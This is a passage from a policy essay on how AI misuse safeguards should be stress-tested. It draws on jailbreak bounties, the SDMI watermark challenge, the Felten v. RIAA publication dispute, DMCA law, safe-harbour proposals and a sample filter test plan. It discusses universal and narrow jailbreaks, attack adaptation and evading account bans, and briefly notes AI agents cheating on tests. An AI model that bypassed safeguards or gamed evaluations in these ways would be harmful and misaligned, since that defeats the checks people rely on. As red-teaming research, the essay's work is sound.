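The bounty's result was still valid, since nobody had reported a universal jailbreak, but the bounty had not tested for the kind of narrow break that took the model off the market for more than two weeks. Anthropic also disputed another researcher's claim to have broken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's Eduard Kovacs, the company said that some of the researcher's examples had not come from the model and that the rest contained only public information.

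In July, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for such disputes that rates jailbreaks for cyberattacks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily it leads to a working attack, and how easily others could find it. A challenge that used the scale could report partial breaks instead of only a win or a loss. A developer would have an interest in assigning low ratings, so Lie and Satyanarayanan's independent judge would still be useful.

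OpenAI has run similar bounties on biological misuse. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would work on ten questions. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed, under a confidentiality agreement. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, without saying whether anyone had won the $25,000. Such a programme can help OpenAI find and repair flaws, but outsiders can't treat it as evidence of security unless they know how many people took part, how long they worked and what they found.

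A challenge also tests only the version of a system that entrants can reach. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Entrants attacking a model with its filters on could not have discovered this.

### Why a break counts for more than survival

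Suppose a system either has a serious flaw or doesn't, and let *q* be the probability that a particular challenge would expose the flaw if it existed. A flawless system always survives, while a flawed one survives with probability 1 − *q*. After a system survives, Bayes' rule gives

odds of a flaw = earlier odds × (1 − q)

If a flaw had a 50% probability before the challenge and *q* is 20%, surviving the challenge lowers that probability to 44%. If *q* is 95%, it falls to about 5%. A verified break raises the probability to 100% whatever *q* was, because a system without the flaw could not have failed in that way. People may still disagree about how serious the flaw is, as they did over Fable 5.

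The value of *q* depends on how much work skilled people did, what they knew and whether they had reason to report a success. Participant numbers and prize money are poor substitutes for that information. SDMI's challenge was short and secretive and offered a small prize, so *q* was probably low for any flaw that was hard to find. The attacks on its watermarks were still strong evidence against them, because Felten's team needed only one working method to break each one.

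## Who may publish a successful attack?

A successful attack is useful evidence only to people who know about it. Felten's team had working attacks on all four SDMI watermarks in October 2000 but did not present them in full until August 2001, because the record industry had warned that publication might be illegal. People who jailbreak AI models probably have less to fear from the law the industry cited, but the contracts they accept when they open an account or join a bounty program can prevent them from publishing just as effectively.

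### What the law forbids

Selling pirated copies of a song was already illegal in the United States. With the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, Congress also made it illegal to get round the technology that protects the song. Section 1201 of the Act contains three bans:

- Nobody may circumvent a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work.
- Nobody may provide technology for circumventing access controls.
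- Nobody may provide technology for circumventing measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, such as copy protection.

*Plaintiffs' Brief in Opposition to RIAA, SDMI And Verance's Motion To Dismiss* (Tien, Scarselli and Barber, 2001) lists three tests for the second and third bans, and meeting any one is enough. The technology must be designed or produced mainly for circumvention, have little other commercial purpose, or be marketed for circumvention. Circumvention includes removing or impairing a protective measure without the copyright owner's authority, which is a fair description of removing a watermark.

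Anyone injured by a violation can sue. A violation is a crime only if it is wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first criminal offence can bring five years in prison and a $500,000 fine.

The Act makes exceptions for encryption research and security testing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that later represented Felten's team, thought the research exception far too narrow. In its *Frequently Asked Questions about Felten & USENIX v. RIAA Legal Case*, EFF objects that researchers must seek authorisation before testing a product, and that the exception doesn't cover tools for defeating copy protection. For Felten's team, the main question was whether a scientific paper explaining how to remove a watermark counts as "technology" that its authors provide.

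### A prize for silence

SDMI's click-through web agreement let entrants attack the supplied clips for three weeks. Computerworld's *SDMI attempts to quash researcher's findings* puts the prize at $10,000 for each technology. Anyone who wanted the prize had to sign a second agreement. According to Tien and colleagues, winners gave SDMI their intellectual property rights in the attack and promised to keep its details secret.

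Felten's team wanted to publish and refused to sign the confidentiality agreement. EFF had called for a boycott of the challenge, partly because it thought entrants might expose themselves to lawsuits under the DMCA. The team's own lawyers soon shared this worry. More than a month after its first story on the break, The Register reported that Felten was withholding the technical details on legal advice. The lawyers thought publishing them might be a crime even though he had never signed the agreement.

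### The letter of 9 April 2001

The Information Hiding Workshop, a conference on watermarks and related techniques, accepted the team's paper in February 2001. One reviewer called it a "tour de force". At the end of March, Felten gave a copy to Joseph Winograd, the chief technology officer of Verance, who had asked for one. A week later Winograd complained that the paper contained "unnecessarily detailed information", such as frequencies and other numbers, which he said would mainly help people who wanted to remove the marks. He had also told SDMI about the paper.

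Three days later Matthew Oppenheim, the record industry lawyer on the contest committee, wrote to Felten on Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) letterhead, signing as secretary of the SDMI Foundation. Oppenheim (2001), in *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, argued that SDMI had waived its DMCA rights only for the duration and purposes of the challenge. He wrote that the click-through agreement did not "expressly authorize" entrants to disclose what they had learned, so publication "could be the subject of a DMCA action". He added that Verance's watermark was already in commercial use.

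Oppenheim accepted that the researchers did not intend to help anyone steal music, and he invited them to work with SDMI on a way to share the academic parts of their research. In the meantime, he urged them to withdraw the paper and make sure the workshop's copies were destroyed. He sent copies of the letter to Princeton's general counsel, the head of its computer science department, the workshop's programme chair, and the commanding officer of the naval laboratory where the programme chair worked.

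The letter did not explain how a paper could violate the DMCA. If the agreement did not authorise publication, SDMI had not waived any claims it might have about the paper, but it would still have needed to show a violation.

### Two weeks of negotiation

Howard Ende, Princeton's general counsel, wrote back on 13 April to ask for that explanation. In *Declaration of Howard Ende* (2001), a sworn statement for the later lawsuit, he says that neither the RIAA nor SDMI ever supplied it. Winograd did send a long list of changes to the paper, which Felten thought would gut it.

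Felten and Winograd discussed their disagreement in a conference call on 20 April. Felten said that scientists have to describe their experiments and results so that colleagues can judge them. Winograd did not object to a paper on the subject, but thought this one was too specific. He compared it to giving out a safe's combination instead of discussing how strong the safe was and how long it took to open.

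Over the following weekend, an early version of the paper appeared online without the team's permission. On 23 April, Verance's outside lawyer, Bruce Turnbull, said the company might seek an injunction to have it taken down. He also made the legal argument missing from Oppenheim's letter, telling the universities that the paper was a recipe for defeating copy protection and that, as Tien and colleagues report, a description in an academic paper could itself be a "technology" under the Act. Verance's chairman, David Leibowitz, said that merely submitting the paper to the workshop had broken the law.

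The workshop's organisers also disagreed among themselves. The programme chair, Ira Moskowitz, moved the paper to the last session and said that everyone with an interest in it, including SDMI and the RIAA, would have to certify that they did not object. *Declaration of John McHugh* (McHugh, 2001) points out that this requirement gave the industry a veto. McHugh, who was the general chair, and other committee members overruled Moskowitz on 24 April and told the team it was welcome to speak.

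The team withdrew its paper, although the workshop was ready to hear it. The team members could not be sure that anyone would pay for their legal defence. Drew Dean knew that his employer, Xerox, would not support him in a lawsuit, and Felten did not know whether Princeton would. On 26 April, Felten told the workshop that the team had decided not to expose themselves, their employers or the organisers to litigation. Another paper about the SDMI challenge had drawn no objections, and it went ahead the next day.

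The withdrawal affected other work too. Min Wu took a chapter about the challenge off her website after a Princeton lawyer told her that leaving it up would be risky. Her adviser tried to withdraw *Analysis of attacks on SDMI audio watermarks* from a conference in Utah, but the organisers had already put it on the conference CDs.

### Did the industry mean to sue?

SDMI responded to the withdrawal with a statement, reprinted with the letter in *A Copy of the Letter Professor Felten Received from the RIAA* (Oppenheim, 2001). SDMI said that it had never planned to sue the team and had written the letter because it felt an obligation to the companies that had submitted their inventions for testing. It described the dispute as one between scientists and left Felten and the watermark companies to settle it.

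The industry later told the court that it had only wanted to start a dialogue. Some evidence supports this. Oppenheim had offered to talk and never wrote that SDMI would sue, and SDMI let the other paper on its challenge go ahead.

But nobody from SDMI or the RIAA told Ende before the withdrawal that they did not intend to sue. Verance, which had the most to lose, did not join the statement, and its lawyers had discussed an injunction three days earlier. The lawyers at both universities took the letter as a threat, and Rice hired outside counsel to prepare for a lawsuit.

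SDMI may well have been telling the truth about its intentions, since an organisation can send a frightening letter while hoping never to sue. But the researchers could not have known this in April. They were reasonable to treat the letter as a threat, and it led to the withdrawal Oppenheim had asked for.

### Felten v. RIAA

On 6 June 2001, eight of the paper's nine authors sued the RIAA, SDMI, Verance and the US Attorney General. USENIX, a computing association whose security symposium had accepted a revised version of the paper, joined the suit. They asked a federal court in New Jersey to declare that publishing the research was legal and that the DMCA violated the constitutional right to free speech.

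The RIAA's general counsel, Cary Sherman, replied the same day. His *Statement by RIAA's Cary Sherman* (Sherman, 2001) called the lawsuit "inexplicable" and suggested that the professor or EFF wanted to keep the publicity going. On 21 June the RIAA (2001) promised the judge, for itself and SDMI, that neither would sue over the papers named in the complaint. Verance gave the same assurance.

That was enough for USENIX, which had been prepared to drop the paper. Felten's team presented it in August, in a session listed as "SDMI/DMCA" (USENIX, 2001).

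The two sides had also tried to settle in the weeks after the team filed the lawsuit. The RIAA's lawyer, David Kendall, later said his side had refused to sign the draft agreement because it lacked the word "dismissed". The researchers wanted to continue the lawsuit because the industry's promise covered only three existing papers, their translations and minor grammar corrections. It didn't cover the book Wu planned to base on her dissertation, or Scott Craver's continuing research on watermarks.

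In July the FBI gave them another reason to worry when it arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer attending a conference in Nevada, under the DMCA. Prosecutors said that he and his employer had designed and sold a program that removed restrictions from electronic books. *Scientific American*, which pays for its articles, had invited Felten to write one, and his lawyers argued that the payment might make him a criminal under the same Act.

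Judge Garrett Brown dismissed the case on 28 November. EFF's *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA* (2001) records his reasons. Federal courts may decide only real disputes, and here one side feared a lawsuit that the other had repeatedly promised not to bring. The papers had since appeared without consequences, and nobody could say whether papers not yet written would violate the Act. The judge thought the researchers, who had compared themselves to Galileo, were more like Don Quixote. He also saw a "night and day" difference between them and Sklyarov, who was accused of selling a tool.

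He also remarked that the Act clearly did not cover the researchers' conduct, but he said this while ruling that he had no power to hear the case, so it gave later researchers little to rely on. The case left open what would happen to someone who published working code. The team had written a program called Tiny Warp to carry out its attack on technology F, and the team's own lawyer told the judge that the Act "absolutely" prohibited publishing it. The defendants had not threatened to sue over the program, and the judge did not rule on it.

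EFF planned to appeal. Its press release, forwarded by McCullagh (2001) in *Federal judge throws out EFF-Felten lawsuit challenging DMCA*, complained that a "plainly hostile" judge had allowed less than 25 minutes of debate. But in February 2002 the team decided not to continue the case. EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) quotes the government's view that the Act does not apply to "scientists attempting to study access control technologies", and the RIAA's statement that Felten should publish because everyone benefits from such research. Felten said the team would have preferred a court ruling it could enforce, but would take the government and the industry at their word.

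These assurances helped Felten's team, but other researchers had already changed their plans. According to EFF's *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al*, an index of the case documents, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson had found severe flaws in an Intel system that protects digital video but would not publish the details because he sometimes travelled to the United States. McHugh reported that the Information Hiding organisers generally thought the country might no longer be a suitable place for the workshop. These accounts show that a threat can affect people who never received one, but they come from supporters of the lawsuit and do not show how many others kept quiet.

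### Does a jailbreak break a lock?

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the DMCA's ban on circumvention, on the advice of the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters of independent AI testing asked for an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, such as whether a model gives biased answers. Finnegan, a law firm, reports that the Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into seven classes and recommended granting three of them in whole or in part. The Office did not recommend the exemption for AI research, and the Library of Congress's final rule (2024) followed its advice.

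IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes the Office's Suzy Wilson, who said that the decision was not a judgement on the research itself, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Office found that the obstacles researchers had described came from the companies that control access to the models, so removing the DMCA's ban would not have removed them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) suggests that Congress or other agencies might deal with issues beyond the Office's authority.

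The decision makes sense because testers usually type jailbreaks into their own accounts, so they already have access to the model. A jailbreak makes the model give a bad answer, but the tester hasn't decrypted a copyrighted work or got past a login. Stealing a model's encrypted weights from a device would look much more like circumvention. The Office's view makes it less likely that ordinary jailbreak testing violates section 1201, although a court could disagree.

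Even a generous exemption would not have covered publishing the tools for circumvention, because this procedure can exempt only the act itself, as EFF noted in 2001. If an AI safeguard counted as an access control, a researcher might have been allowed to defeat it but not to release the program that did so.

The next round has begun. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says that on 28 October 2026 the Office proposed to renew all but one of the existing exemptions and sorted the other requests into ten classes. The Office's overview does not list the classes, so it does not show whether AI research is among them. The first comments are due on 7 December, and renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

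### Accounts, bounties and safe harbours

If the obstacle is a company's control of its model, the company's own rules matter more than the DMCA. In 2024, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited users from bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy prohibited jailbreaking without its approval. Such rules are useful because a researcher and a would-be poisoner may send the same prompts, and the company needs to be able to stop the poisoner. But the rules also let a company close the account of anyone who finds a flaw, either because the company is annoyed or because an automatic system flagged the account.

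*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow agreed rules on disclosure. Developers would also protect these testers from losing their accounts, for example by letting universities vouch for them or by offering an independent appeal. Some companies already ran programmes that gave selected researchers special access, but Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute because the company chooses who takes part.

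The legal promise resembles the one SDMI gave its entrants for three weeks, but it also covers publication. SDMI's agreement covered only the attack, and Oppenheim used that omission against the team. A safe harbour that protects testing but does not mention publishing the findings would leave researchers in the same position.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of co-authors, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so telling only the first company leaves the rest exposed.

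Bounties meet some of these needs by giving testers permission, money and somebody to report to. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks could become part of a standard report. But a private bounty protects only the people the company admits, not an outsider who finds a flaw while using an ordinary account.

Bounties can also restrict publication. OpenAI ran its GPT-5.5 bounty under a confidentiality agreement, much as SDMI had offered money for silence. OpenAI has a stronger reason for secrecy, since instructions for a biological weapon are far more dangerous than a method for copying songs. This danger is a good reason to keep the prompts and the model's answers confidential, but a weaker reason to conceal whether anybody won. Anthropic has published the number of attempts, the hours worked and the flaws found without giving away the attacks, though it still decided what to publish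 and when.

A fairer confidentiality agreement would keep the dangerous details secret for a fixed period but let the tester say that the safeguard had failed. Software researchers commonly report a flaw privately, give the vendor a deadline, often 90 days, and publish when the deadline passes or a fix is ready. The deadline gives the vendor time to fix the flaw and a reason to do so promptly.

### The case for publishing

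Felten told the workshop that buyers gain from knowing how well a product works. In his own case, Verance denied that anyone had beaten its watermark, and without the paper its customers would have had little besides the company's word. The same applies to a newspaper that relies on a watermark to identify fake speech.

Outsiders also need details to check a claim. For example, Anthropic disputed one researcher's claim to have broken Fable 5. Without details, a claim that a safeguard has failed can be as unreliable as a claim that it is secure.

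Publication also helps designers. McHugh pointed out that ciphers had become strong through repeated cycles of design, attack and redesign, and saw no reason why watermarks should be different. The second BOWS watermark supports his view, because its designers changed features that attacks on the first had exploited.

### The case for holding back

Winograd objected that the paper would let people with no special expertise remove his company's watermark. He was right that a detailed description lowers the skill an attacker needs. The amount of harm depends on how long attackers would have taken to find the method themselves.

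SDMI had little to gain from secrecy, because another group had published its own results and the leaked paper was already online when Felten withdrew the talk. Secrecy would achieve even less against some attacks on AI watermarks, which use ordinary software for cleaning up recordings.

Skilled testers have found universal jailbreaks in well-protected models within days, so keeping such a method secret does not delay a skilled attacker for long. Secrecy is most useful against the much larger number of people who could copy a jailbreak but never write one, and it may stop them altogether. However, these people are less likely to notice when the model gives them wrong instructions.

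Publishing the original prompt does less damage once the developer has blocked the method, as Anthropic did with the one that Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5. It can still do harm because the prompt can suggest variations that the repair misses, and the same prompt may still work on another company's model. So a developer should test variations and warn its competitors before anyone publishes the details.

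Nobody can patch a disc that a customer has taken home or an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Researchers who break such a safeguard have no fix to wait for, although a short delay before publishing can still give people time to stop relying on it. The best time to publish is before the safeguard is released. In October 2000, the record labels had not yet put any of the proposed Phase II marks on their music, so a published attack could still have saved them from choosing a bad one. Verance's technology was already on the market, so publishing an attack on it could also do harm by helping people copy music already on sale.

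These considerations lead to different answers for the result of an attack and for a working method:

| | Result: what failed, under which conditions, after how much work | Working method: code, exact settings or prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer can repair the safeguard** | Publish soon, after a short warning to the developer | Publish after the repair and tests of similar attacks, or at a fixed deadline if the danger is limited |
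| **Nobody can repair copies already released** | Publish promptly, so that people stop relying on the safeguard | Publish if the likely harm is small or attackers already have the method; otherwise show it only to trusted testers |

Some details could go in either column. Felten's paper contained the frequencies of the notches in technology B and the formula for warping technology F, and a competent programmer could have turned either into a tool. Readers also needed many of these numbers to check that the attacks were real. Winograd would have put them in the right-hand column, while Felten would have put them in the left.

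Felten had the better argument about the music watermark. The likely harm was some extra copying of songs that people could already copy from a CD, and readers could use the numbers to judge a product the industry was about to rely on. Publishing a jailbreak that reliably produces instructions for a biological weapon would likely do much more harm, and few readers need the exact prompt. An independent laboratory could receive the prompt, confirm that it works, and publish the success rate, the effort required and the model version. The developer should not be the only one to receive it, because a company about to sell the model has the same reason to play down a break as Verance had.

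## How should an AI safeguard be stress-tested?

A useful stress test tells a customer or regulator how much skilled work it takes to get past a safeguard, and under what conditions. The watermark contests and jailbreak bounties each did part of this, and their mistakes suggest a procedure:

1. State who the attacker is and what the safeguard should prevent.
2. Give testers at least the access that this attacker would have.
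3. Let them revise their attacks as they learn.
4. Pay skilled people and record their hours.
5. Decide beforehand what counts as a successful attack.
6. Check that the scoring works.
7. Measure how much the safeguard hinders legitimate users.
8. Test again after every repair, with new attackers.
9. Report failures and effort in full.

### Deciding what to test

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed safety case for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The developer's threat model describes a novice who works alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer claims that its safeguards keep the expected harm from such people below a fixed threshold.

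A developer that skips this step may test for the wrong thing. Participants in Anthropic's bounty on Fable 5 looked for universal jailbreaks, but a narrow one led to the model's suspension.

A safeguard may survive a test only because the testers had less access than a real attacker would. SDMI's entrants, for instance, had no player to experiment with at home. Clymer and colleagues propose giving testers information about the safeguards, other AI models and a cash budget. Testers could also buy jailbreaks on black markets, because a novice who can't write one may be able to buy one.

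Testers also have to adapt their attacks, since a fixed list finds only the flaws that its writers expected. Adapting takes many queries, and account bans would interrupt the testing. In Clymer and colleagues' plan, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them but lets them continue. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the tester's recorded hours for each ban. If a new account took three hours to get and a tester earned ten bans, the developer would add 30 hours.

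### From hours to risk

Recorded hours can feed an estimate of risk. Suppose an attacker with an unprotected model would make Q useful requests a day, so that *r* requests take r/Q days. Let E(r) be the extra time it takes to get those requests past the safeguards. If p₀(t) is the chance of causing the harm after *t* days with the unprotected model, and p₁(t) the chance with the protected one, Clymer and colleagues assume that

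p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q)

At three requests a day, for example, 60 requests take 20 days. If getting them past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people would give up before then. The expected harm per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p₁(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long attackers keep trying. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker pays once to find or buy the method, and E(r) hardly grows after that.

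Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Experts have to guess how many people would attempt such a crime and how long they would persist. A safeguard test supplies only E(r), but a developer can at least measure that.

Hours of testing are weak evidence that a safeguard works if the testers are unskilled or aren't trying. The hypothetical developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a wage plus a bonus for results, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors own no shares in the company, because shareholders gain if the product launches. The developer also runs a bug bounty to bring in people with other ideas.

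### Scoring the attacks

The developer should set the standard for success before anyone attacks the safeguard. Otherwise, it could adjust the standard to suit the result. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).

Clymer and colleagues also consider how much feedback testers should get. The most realistic test penalises testers for wrong answers, because wrong answers would waste a real attacker's time. The test is easiest if testers get the right answers in advance, so they can see where the model went wrong. Clymer and colleagues chose a middle course, withholding the answers but letting testers make a submission every five minutes without penalty. This probably makes the safeguard look somewhat weaker than it is, which is safer than making it look stronger.

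Somebody then has to check the scoring service, or it may fail like SDMI's oracle for technology D. Organisers can catch such faults by submitting known successes and known failures before the test and every day while it runs. Tests of AI agents need extra care because models can cheat on them, as NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* reports. (NIST is the US standards agency, and CAISI is its AI testing centre.)

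A filter that blocked every request would survive any attack but be useless, so testers should also send it a large sample of harmless requests, including hard cases from people such as chemistry teachers. They should send these to the same version of the filter that they attack. Otherwise, a different version may pass each test, and the developer may have no version that both resists attack and is tolerable to customers.

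### After a repair

A repaired filter has to be tested again, because the earlier result doesn't apply to it. The retest needs new testers, because the previous ones may return to ideas that worked before, and the developer may have trained the filter on their prompts.

Clymer and colleagues would continue testing for as long as the model is available. If the estimated risk approached the threshold, the developer would have a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation with example values, risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. They note that a month is arbitrary, and too long if a jailbreak could lead to large-scale harm within days. NIST (2026) has also announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it says supports continuously monitoring and updating AI security.

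The final report should include failed safeguards, partial breaks and hours spent on unsuccessful attacks. Suppose a weak safeguard has a 20% chance of surviving any one test. If a developer runs ten independent tests, the safeguard has an 89% chance of surviving at least one, and readers who see only a test it survived will be misled.

### Scoring builders and breakers together

Most security contests reward only people who break or defend existing systems. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest that also rewards building secure software. Teams spend about two weeks writing a program to a common specification, two weeks attacking one another's programs with full access to the source code, and two weeks fixing the flaws.

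Builders earn points for correct, fast programs and lose points for each distinct flaw. They lose four times as many points for a security failure as for an ordinary bug. Breakers gain points for the flaws they find, but teams that find the same flaw share the points. This gives breakers a reason to look where others haven't, which partly addresses Schneier's complaint about duplicated work.

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) analysed three contests with 156 teams. Breakers who had also built a qualifying program found about four more security bugs than other breakers, after allowing for team size and the contest they entered. Building a program may teach people how similar programs fail, or the qualifying teams may have been better programmers. Automated analysis tools gave breakers no significant advantage.

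The joint score also showed a trade-off between speed and security. C and C++ programs won more points for speed, but their odds of containing a reported security bug were about 11 times those of programs in statically typed languages such as Java and Go. A contest that ended after the building phase would have rewarded the speed and missed the bugs. AI filters have a similar trade-off between avoiding false refusals and resisting attacks.

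During the fixing phase, teams' fixes covered only 23% to 45% of the valid bug reports, and offering prizes to lower-ranked teams didn't help. The organisers relied on fixes to identify duplicate reports, so they could not use the final security scores as a good measure of quality.

The third contest also had a fault in its scoring rules, which let breakers turn ordinary bugs into apparent security failures. The organisers noticed only after the contest ended. They reclassified the bugs, but breakers might have spent more time on real security flaws if the scoring had been right from the start.

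The participants were students writing small programs, so the numbers may not apply to AI filters. Still, developers could use the same format by having their filter teams attack one another's filters and counting false refusals in the score.

### What institutions and laws ask for

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. GovAI recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Developers should also judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model. For example, a result for Anthropic's public service would not have applied to the unfiltered access its contractors had.

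The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, has five steps. Developers state what the safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers they have in mind. They then describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment and decide whether all this is sufficient. The institute wants third parties to gather or check the evidence, but it accepts static tests as one kind of evidence. Its summary of the steps sets no minimum effort and doesn't mention legitimate users.

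NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) recommends testers who have relevant expertise, are independent of the developer and know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. If they have less time or skill than a real attacker, the developer should consider making their task easier. NIST also suggests waiving the terms of service for testers, repeating the test when the developer adds safeguards, and recording the testers' expertise, access and time. Its recommendations on attacking safeguards don't include measuring false refusals or checking the scoring service.

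NIST's guidelines are voluntary and unfinished. Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), updated in March 2026, mentions no version later than the second draft of January 2025. NIST has since drafted other guides. According to ExecutiveGov, one on benchmarks recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid overgeneralising. Another covers uplift, the extra help that a model gives its user, and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. NIST also tests models under agreements that give it privileged access before and after release, but NIST (2026) describes the sharing of results as confidential, which limits how useful they are to customers.

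The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary too, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The code's safety chapter covers only the few providers of the most advanced models.

Appendix 3.2 of that chapter requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities using state-of-the-art methods that match what likely misusers could do (quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025)). This supports giving testers realistic access and letting them adapt. The chapter also recognises the importance of continuously assessing safeguards once they are in place.

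Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators unless, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or the developer can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could excuse a developer just when skilled attackers are scarce. As these sources describe them, neither appendix sets a minimum number of testing hours or a pass mark.

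US state laws mostly deal with safeguard testing indirectly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes as the first such duty in any state. An auditor who checked only whether a developer had followed its own framework could approve a safeguard that nobody had seriously attacked. The audit would be much more informative if the auditor also asked how many hours the testers spent, what access they had and which of their attacks succeeded.

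### A test plan for one filter

Suppose a company hosts a model with a filter that should stop it from helping anyone make a chemical weapon. The attacker is a novice who uses an ordinary account and may copy a jailbreak that somebody more skilled has published or sold. The company therefore hires skilled testers, and puts this claim to the test:

*Skilled people who know how the filter works need at least 200 hours of work, on average, to find a universal jailbreak.*

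A jailbreak counts as universal if one method gets useful answers to at least eight of ten test questions. An answer is useful if independent chemists judge it at least half as good as the unprotected model's answer. The questions are harmless substitutes that the filter treats as forbidden, so nobody has to produce dangerous instructions. The company also reports any method that works on four to seven questions as a partial break.

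Testers work at three levels of access:

| Access | Testers and hours | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account, with monitoring and bans switched on | 5 × 60 = 300 | see whether the company notices attacks in time |
| Account without bans, plus a full description of the filter | 10 × 60 = 600 | test the main claim |
| Copy of the filter on an isolated computer | 10 × 60 = 600 | find flaws that outsiders might miss |

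The budget is $400,000:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Wages for 1,500 hours at $120 | $180,000 |
| Bonuses for successful attacks | $60,000 |
| Independent graders | $30,000 |
| Test on harmless requests | $20,000 |
| Building and checking the scoring service | $10,000 |
| Retest after a repair (600 hours plus bonuses) | $90,000 |
| Coordination and public report | $10,000 |

The company tests the filter on harmless requests first because this test is cheap. It wants the filter to refuse no more than 0.2% of ordinary requests. If the filter refuses at most 12 in a random sample of 10,000, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. If the filter refuses more, the company adjusts it before paying anyone to attack it.

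By the rule of three, 600 hours without a universal jailbreak would support the main claim with 95% confidence, if testers find such jailbreaks at a steady average rate. The company sets these stopping rules in advance:

- The main test ends after 600 hours or at the first verified universal jailbreak. If there is a jailbreak, the filter has failed.
- If the scoring service misjudges a daily check, testing pauses until the company has repaired it and graders have rescored earlier submissions.
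- If a universal jailbreak found with the copied filter also works through an ordinary account, the company repairs the flaw before release, even if the main test found nothing.
- After a repair, ten new testers start again from zero hours.

After a single jailbreak, the company might want to extend the main test. One jailbreak in 950 hours would also support the claim if the company had planned 950 hours from the start. But extending the test only after a jailbreak gives the filter a second chance to pass. A filter that takes testers exactly 200 hours on average to break would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

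Good filters would often fail under this plan. A filter that takes testers an average of 1,000 hours to break, five times as long as claimed, would fail the main test 45% of the time.

If no tester at any level finds a universal jailbreak, and the filter refuses nine harmless requests, the company can publish this sentence:

*Ten paid experts who knew how version 1 of our filter worked each attacked it for 60 hours, and none found a method that got useful answers to eight of our ten chemistry questions; the same version refused 9 of 10,000 ordinary requests.*

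The company can add that the result supports an average of at least 200 hours per universal jailbreak if the steady-rate assumption holds. That assumption may be wrong, because nobody worked for more than 60 hours and some flaws may take one person 100 hours to find. The result doesn't cover other subjects or the next version of the filter. If the filter passed only after a repair, the company must also report the earlier failure.

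### Cost, leaks and familiar testers

A small company may not have $400,000, and stronger claims cost more to support. To support a claim that a break takes 2,000 hours on average, testers would have to work for 6,000 hours without success, at $720,000 in wages alone. The company can make a weaker claim, which needs a shorter test, or share the cost with others that use the same filter. For very strong claims, the test is too expensive for anyone, and a developer needs other evidence. For example, if the model can't do the dangerous task even without safeguards, the developer can use what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls an inability safety case.

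Testers could also leak what they learn. A report summary on the policy website Smart Thinking recommends giving outside evaluators only the access and data they need, and for a limited time. In the plan above, the copied filter stays on an isolated computer. Neither measure stops a tester from remembering a method and selling it later. Bonuses make reporting more attractive, and the developer described by Clymer and colleagues would buy jailbreaks on the black market if they became cheap enough for a novice to afford. The risk of leaks is a good reason to vet testers and repair flaws quickly, but it doesn't justify forgoing tests, because the flaws exist either way and attackers may find them first.

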